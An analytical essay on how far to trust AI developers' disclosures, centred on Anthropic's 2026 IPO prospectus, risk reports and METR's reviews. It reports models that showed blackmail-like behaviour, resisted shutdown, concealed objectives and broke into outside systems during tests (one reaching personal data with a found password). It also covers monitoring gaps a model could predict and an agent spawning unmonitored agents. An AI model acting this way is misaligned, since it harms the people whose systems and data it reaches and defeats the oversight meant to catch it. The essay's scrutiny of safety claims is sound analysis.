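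Routine warnings are very weak evidence of danger. Suppose a company with dangerous models would always warn investors that its models might cause harm, and a company with safe models would do so 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the models were dangerous should raise that estimate to 21%.

### Risks that have already happened

Courts are less forgiving when a company warns that something might happen and knows that it already has.

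According to a lawsuit by investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, Google discovered in March 2018 that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for three years. An internal memo warned executives that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest". Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault that October. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the central claims to proceed. It held that describing a risk as purely hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million.

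The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the episode had not yet harmed its business. The court held that the warning could still mislead, because it presented the improper access itself as something that might happen. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

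Both rulings settled only that investors could continue their lawsuits. The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, had taken a narrower view in an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply, so its lawyers had good reason to distinguish what had already happened from what might happen.

When a company writes in its prospectus that something "has" happened, it almost certainly has. Its lawyers probably didn't know of an important example if it writes only that something "could" happen, but this inference is much weaker because the company may have judged an event too minor to mention or may never have detected it.

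### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing of roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, and called the prospectus "unusually candid".

Length is a poor measure of candour. Axios' chart of the same word counts shows 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products raise no comparable fears. Many of Anthropic's pages deal with ordinary business problems. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists difficulty keeping staff, the supply of computing power, local opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

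The prospectus's most widely quoted warning, about existential risk, is one of its least informative. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic said only that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about such a risk from advanced AI without proper safeguards. Those concerns were already widely known after two employees' public warnings in September, so Anthropic could hardly have left them out. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already included a spoof of the company's risk factors that opened with the collapse of civilisation.

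Anthropic's leaders have been blunter elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger considerably. His view seems stronger than Mills's on this subject, because an unusual warning can still be milder than what the company's chief executive believes.

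Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. This describes past events, but the company had published its blackmail test 17 months earlier. The wording may have changed during drafting. A Reuters report on a draft, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), said that the models "could" behave this way, whereas Mills, describing the final filing, wrote that they "have". If the documents themselves differed, and not just the journalists' paraphrases, this is the sort of change that the Alphabet and Facebook rulings encourage.

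Of all the statements about misalignment in the prospectus, those about measurement look most like statements against interest. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan reports that in the final filing, Anthropic described models as having become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warned that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". That last statement is a forecast and would be hard to prove false, but the others describe the present and cast doubt on the tests on which Anthropic's own rating of "low" risk partly depends. Specialists had already read similar statements in system cards, so these added only modestly to what they knew.

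Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. The disclosure is weak evidence of candour because the company had already admitted to break-ins that summer. However, Section 11 makes the account more reliable, because leaving out another known break-in as serious as these could have led to expensive lawsuits. Readers can therefore be more confident that Anthropic knew of no others that serious.

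Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The accompanying admission does not make this reassurance more credible, but the penalty for lying does somewhat, because investors could sue if the company had found such evidence. The penalty gives less assurance that Anthropic did not look for evidence and miss it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits facts that undermine its basis.

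Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The first admission is true but vague, since it covers anything from a harmless trick to a serious failure. The second is more specific, and lawyers would quote it if an attack occurred, but it also makes the models sound powerful.

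Anthropic evidently thought about such consequences. It warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). It also warned of "political backlash" against its safety positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These passages suggest that the company considers its admissions damaging. But they are themselves risk factors, which lawyers might have included even if they thought the danger remote.

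The prospectus is therefore most informative where it makes specific statements about the past and present, such as those about the break-ins and the limits of testing. The general warnings about what AI could do are mostly routine legal protection. An exact forecast could also be informative, but Anthropic had little reason to risk making one.

Omissions from the prospectus are harder to interpret, because the duty to disclose exists for investors' benefit. Chakravorti, who maintains a register of harms from AI, observes that Anthropic described dangers as possible costs to itself. The company mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of professional skills. This shows only that its lawyers didn't think investors needed to hear about these harms, not that the company considers them unlikely. The September draft also omitted how much Anthropic spends on safety research,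 although the company had said that month that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week.

### The share sale

Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold about 24 million more. The share price surged on 19 November, the first day of trading, according to AP's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026).

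The first-day rise measures the difference between the price that Anthropic and its banks chose and the price that investors then paid, so it doesn't show that the warnings cost the company nothing. New shares usually rise on their first day, by nearly a fifth on average in the United States since 1980. If the warnings had persuaded the banks to set a lower price, the rise would have been larger.

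If investors would have paid $90 a share for the same company without the warnings, Anthropic lost $7 on each new share, or about $6.7 billion, even though the price rose the next day. Nobody can observe the price without the warnings, and Anthropic could not lawfully have omitted the important ones. Most of the facts were already public, so investors would have allowed for them whatever the prospectus contained.

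A better test would measure how Anthropic's value changed when a damaging fact first came out. The shares were not trading publicly then, but prediction markets offered rough estimates of the company's value. Mowshowitz reports that those estimates fell by about 4% after news of disappointing revenue growth. Their change around the first reports of the break-ins would be much better evidence than the first-day rise, though it would not separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of disclosing them.

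### Reporting incidents to the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report incidents from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also penalise materially false statements. The maximum fine in California is $1 million for each violation, while New York's is $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

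These fines are tiny for the largest companies. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and at that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Fear of bad publicity after a violation probably matters more.

California's reporting duty is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The false murder tip, and probably most of the break-ins by Claude models, would not have qualified. A developer that reports nothing to California may therefore have had many incidents like those Anthropic published voluntarily. SB 53 also exempts individual reports from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them. From 2027 the emergency services office must publish anonymised annual summaries.

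Illinois has tried to improve detection. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the earlier model, a fine raises L, while an audit raises q, the chance that someone discovers what the developer hid. A modest fine does little to deter a company that is confident it won't be caught, so audits could make the reporting duties considerably more effective if auditors have free access to the developer's records.

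### Leniency for those who report

Regulators can also encourage reporting by protecting the people who do it. The best-known example comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

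The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it finds out about the violation some other way. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports.

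Protection of this kind makes each report weaker evidence of candour. Suppose 100 companies each have an incident, and half are candid while the other half are strategic. The candid companies report 90% of the time with or without protection, while the strategic ones report 10% of the time without it and 80% of the time with it. Protection then increases the number of reports from 50 to 85, but lowers the share of reporting companies that are candid from 90% to 53%.

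The prospect of protection can also affect how people describe what they did. A pilot who wants protection has a reason to present a violation as accidental, just as Harris had a reason to present himself as a minor figure in Williamson's drug business. The pilot's report is still good evidence that the violation occurred.

The bargain suits aviation because NASA collects reports to find hazards and doesn't need to know which pilots are honest. A regulator that mainly wants to learn how AI models fail should probably accept it too, and protect developers that report promptly. But the public also wants to know which developers to trust, and anonymous, protected reports would help little with that. Regulators would need other evidence about the companies, such as audits that the companies don't control.

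## Reassurances attached to admissions, and what is left out

In 2026 Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had put the models online, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, according to a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

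The break-ins were real, and readers had good reason to believe the company's admission because it was embarrassing. That embarrassment was no evidence for the explanation, which was an attached reassurance, a favourable statement published together with an admission. But people tend to judge a speaker as a whole. In the mock trials described earlier, revealing bad news first seemed to work by making the side that revealed it more credible, which would help that side on every other point it argued.

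### How Anthropic concluded that the risk was low

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 contains both admissions and reassurances. The misalignment section covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. In it, Anthropic considers eight ways a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, or copying itself to outside computers. The company rated the overall risk "low".

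Much of the argument rests on the claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that Anthropic thinks they could not plan and carry out serious misbehaviour without leaving signs that its staff would notice. If so, the absence of such signs is reassuring. The main evidence is that the models do badly in tests of secret reasoning and disguised action. However, a model that was good at hiding things might hide that ability too, and Anthropic listed this possibility among the limitations of its case. It also conceded that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities did.

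Another step relies on monitoring. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to think about or attempt something harmful many times before it succeeded, so Anthropic would catch it at least once. If a model makes ten attempts and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 89%. If the chance per attempt is only 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%. It could fall close to zero if the model knew what was not monitored, and Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

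Several of the failures Anthropic admitted elsewhere in the report weaken these steps. Anthropic accidentally exposed written reasoning to the scoring system in an estimated 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and 2.7% of Mythos 5's. It had believed it had removed almost all such leaks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the error had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning. In another case, an employee's AI agent started further agents on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring them, and staff noticed only after an agent deleted other people's jobs.

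Readers who admire Anthropic for publishing these failures may find its rating of "low" easier to accept. But the failures should make them more doubtful, because the rating depends on Anthropic being able to read its models' reasoning and watch what they do. Mowshowitz became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

Even the rating combines an admission with a reassurance. Anthropic raised it from "very low" because of the summer's cybersecurity incidents, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as The Next Web reported.

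### One passage, statement by statement

A short passage in Anthropic's report, quoted by Mowshowitz, suits the remark-by-remark treatment that *Williamson* requires. It describes a mistake in training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared example conversations to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour, but because of a bug, the model also learned to imitate the bad behaviour in the examples.

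One effect was on "prefill susceptibility", roughly how likely a model is to continue misbehaving when someone has written misbehaviour into the conversation under the model's name.

| What Anthropic stated | Type |
|---|---|
| A bug taught the model to engage in bad behaviour as well as to report it | Damaging |
| This early version did worse on harmlessness, sycophancy and prefill susceptibility | Damaging |
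| Its susceptibility to one type of prefill was about twice Mythos Preview's at a comparable stage | Damaging |
| The final model became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Neutral |
| Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour | Self-serving |
| Anthropic restarted training from before the faulty examples | Self-serving |
| It did so "out of an abundance of caution" | Self-serving |

The damaging statements are easy to believe because outsiders would probably never have found this bug and Anthropic had little reason to invent it. The self-serving statements may well be true too, but each needs independent evidence.

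To support the claim that the fix largely worked, Anthropic would need results from the same tests before and after the fix, preferably run by outsiders. A figure would also show how much bad behaviour remained, since "largely" is vague. An auditor with access to the training logs could confirm which saved version of the model Anthropic restarted from.

The phrase about caution is the hardest to support. It implies that the repaired model would have been acceptable and that Anthropic did more than it had to. Mowshowitz thought restarting was simply the right response. Anthropic had worried that the faulty examples might leave subtle traces in the model, which makes the restart seem less optional. To justify the phrase, the company would have to compare the restarted model with a repaired one and find no important difference.

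A single sentence can contain both an admission and a reassurance that need to be assessed separately. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of its most sensitive computers, "though we are making efforts to improve". A court following *Williamson* could accept the admission but would want separate evidence for the reassurance, such as monthly figures for the share of activity that Anthropic monitors.

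Favourable statements can also be slightly too broad without anyone intending to deceive. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later it amended the document to clarify that red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. To its credit, Anthropic listed the change publicly, but readers who had trusted the original wording would have thought the system better tested than it was.

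### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR's October review gives some of the independent support that the overall rating needs. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. METR had better access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material and interviews with staff.

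The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' capabilities still being limited, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

The reason the risk is low determines how long the reassurance will last. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.2%. If a more capable successor is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the risk rises to 4%. Good evidence of alignment would lower the chance of misalignment and might keep the risk small as models improved. Limited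 capability lowers only the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and developers are working hard to make their models more capable.

The withheld examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That affects the earlier calculation, since a lower chance of catching each attempt can greatly reduce the chance of catching any. The public version showed some of the weaknesses. A second stage of monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems that the first stage had found. The remaining alerts led staff to read roughly 50 records a week.

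Someone who read only the public report could therefore have believed every admission in it and still overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic's decision not to veto this criticism is decent evidence of candour, but blocking a review by a well-known evaluator would also have been risky.

### Sound conclusions from weak evidence

METR had made similar complaints before. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about AI automating research, it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and other later evidence indicated that the model couldn't automate research in any key field.

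METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no", and a reader of the summary could not have spotted the mistake. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed a report on sabotage by the same model and found the evidence mostly clear but the reasoning weak in places. METR also thought the alignment tests might be less reliable because models sometimes notice that they are being tested.

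A company can reach the right answer for poor reasons, particularly when the answer is easy. While models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, careful and careless methods will both produce a rating of "low". A series of correct low ratings is therefore weak evidence that the methods would detect a higher risk.

### Ten findings, three of them published

A developer can also mislead readers without writing anything false or exaggerated. Suppose a company makes ten damaging findings about a model and scores their severity from 1 to 10, with one at each level. It publishes the three mildest in full, with supporting records, and outsiders confirm all three.

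A reader who takes the three published findings as typical will put the average severity at 2 and may assume that the worst problem is about a 3. The true average is 5.5 and the worst finding is a 10. Checking the published findings won't correct this mistake, because they are all accurate, and it could make matters worse, since each confirmation increases the reader's trust in the company.

The company could avoid this bias by choosing three findings at random. There are 120 ways to choose three from ten, and only one gives the three mildest. But in 35 of the 120 combinations, or 29%, none of the three worst findings appears. Anthropic described the process failures in its August report as a "representative sample". This worried Mowshowitz a bit, as did signs that the company had withheld something entirely from its account of how well its monitoring performed in tests. The claim that the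 sample is representative is itself self-serving, and outsiders could check it only if they had the full list and knew how Anthropic had chosen from it.

Leaving out uncertainty can have a similar effect. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI automating research, as an early warning of danger. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the internal version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

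The public sentence gave the company's best guess correctly but left out the doubt expressed in the internal version, so readers would have thought the warning threshold was further away than Anthropic's staff did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

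### How outsiders could detect omissions

If a developer announced a list of ten tests before running them and then published three results, readers would know that seven were missing. The list would have to include difficult tests, because otherwise the developer could choose only ones it expected the model to pass. The developer would also have to keep the exact questions secret so that nobody could train the model to answer them.

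Developers can also leave out results from before or after a fix. Dillon Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 for publishing both, having found that leading developers rarely tested their models at both stages. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous request 40% of the time, and a filter reduces this to 2%. Publishing only the 2% hides how much depends on the filter, while publishing only the 40% makes the product sound more dangerous than it is. During the eleven months when Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors, the results that applied to them were those from tests without the filters.

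Readers also need to know how many tests a company ran. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs. A test of 20 runs has a 36% chance of finding no misbehaviour. If the company repeats that test five times, the chance of at least one test with no misbehaviour is 89%, and the company could publish that result truthfully. The number of tests matters for alarming results too, since researchers who try hundreds of scenarios will probably find one in which a model behaves terribly.

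The most direct remedy is to let auditors see the unpublished findings. Even preparing for an outside review can help, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting records for METR.

Such auditors need independence as well as access. A developer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, and will be more tempted to do so if the risks grow. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared. The company did ask Claude to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction, which took 24 minutes according to The Next Web. Such a check may catch careless mistakes, but a developer's own model is not an independent auditor, especially on whether that model can be trusted.

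### Reasons for withholding material

Developers have good reasons for not publishing everything. An exact description of the gaps in a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a future model trained on it. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted parts of its pilot risk report because the material could help people misuse its models or was commercially sensitive. METR read the redacted passages, and Anthropic asked it whether the redactions were appropriate.

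Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the company's redactions to METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was going. Brinsa recounts that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The safety reasons for withholding details are often strongest when the findings are worst. Publishing a trick that disables monitoring is more dangerous than publishing one that slightly weakens it, and it also embarrasses the company more. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether a developer redacted a paragraph to protect the public or its own reputation.

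A reviewer who has read an omitted paragraph can help readers judge the omission. In its November assessment, METR was free to say where a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers still can't see that evidence, but they know roughly how much is missing and won't mistake the gap for an absence of bad news.

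### When a record of admissions deserves trust

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in his October 2026 reply to Calvin by listing acts that he said had been good for safety but burdensome for Anthropic. They included supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, using strict biological filters, delaying Mythos and publishing extensive reports. Mowshowitz agreed that these had been a heavy burden on the company but thought other considerations had forced it to do several of them. Calvin's own list included the letter to Congress and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

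Even if Amodei's list far outweighs Calvin's, it mainly shows that Anthropic cares about safety. A company can give up revenue for safety and still overestimate how well its monitoring works.

A better argument for trust starts with admissions that outsiders have verified. People reasonably rely on past honesty because nobody can check every statement. Toffel and Short's research on polluting factories suggests that organisations that report their own violations can deserve some trust about their general conduct. It would be unreasonable to treat a developer with years of confirmed admissions the same as one that has never admitted anything.

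The record deserves more trust if someone other than the developer chose the cases. Suppose an auditor draws 20 serious incidents at random from a developer's logs and checks whether the developer had published each one. A candid developer that publishes 98% of its serious incidents would have published all 20 about 67% of the time. A strategic developer that hides a fifth of them would have published all 20 about 1% of the time. Finding all 20 published therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 58, which would raise a reader's belief that the developer is candid from 50% to 98%. Twenty admissions the developer picked itself would be much weaker evidence, because a strategic company with enough minor incidents could easily supply them.

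The logs must also be reasonably complete, which they may not be, since Anthropic has had unmonitored agents. They should include some incidents that nobody else was likely to expose. The people and incentives that produced the record should still be in place.

Under those conditions, a reader can believe the developer's next report of a break-in without waiting for the victim to confirm it, and can take some comfort from a year in which the developer reports none. The reader has less reason to trust the developer's rating of overall risk, unless outsiders have tested its earlier ratings, including some that turned out to be high.

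A developer's honesty about failures it can survive also doesn't guarantee honesty about one that would ruin it. When Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, Axios reported that the company was not broadly slowing its development. Anthropic's record doesn't yet show how it would report a finding that required it to stop development.
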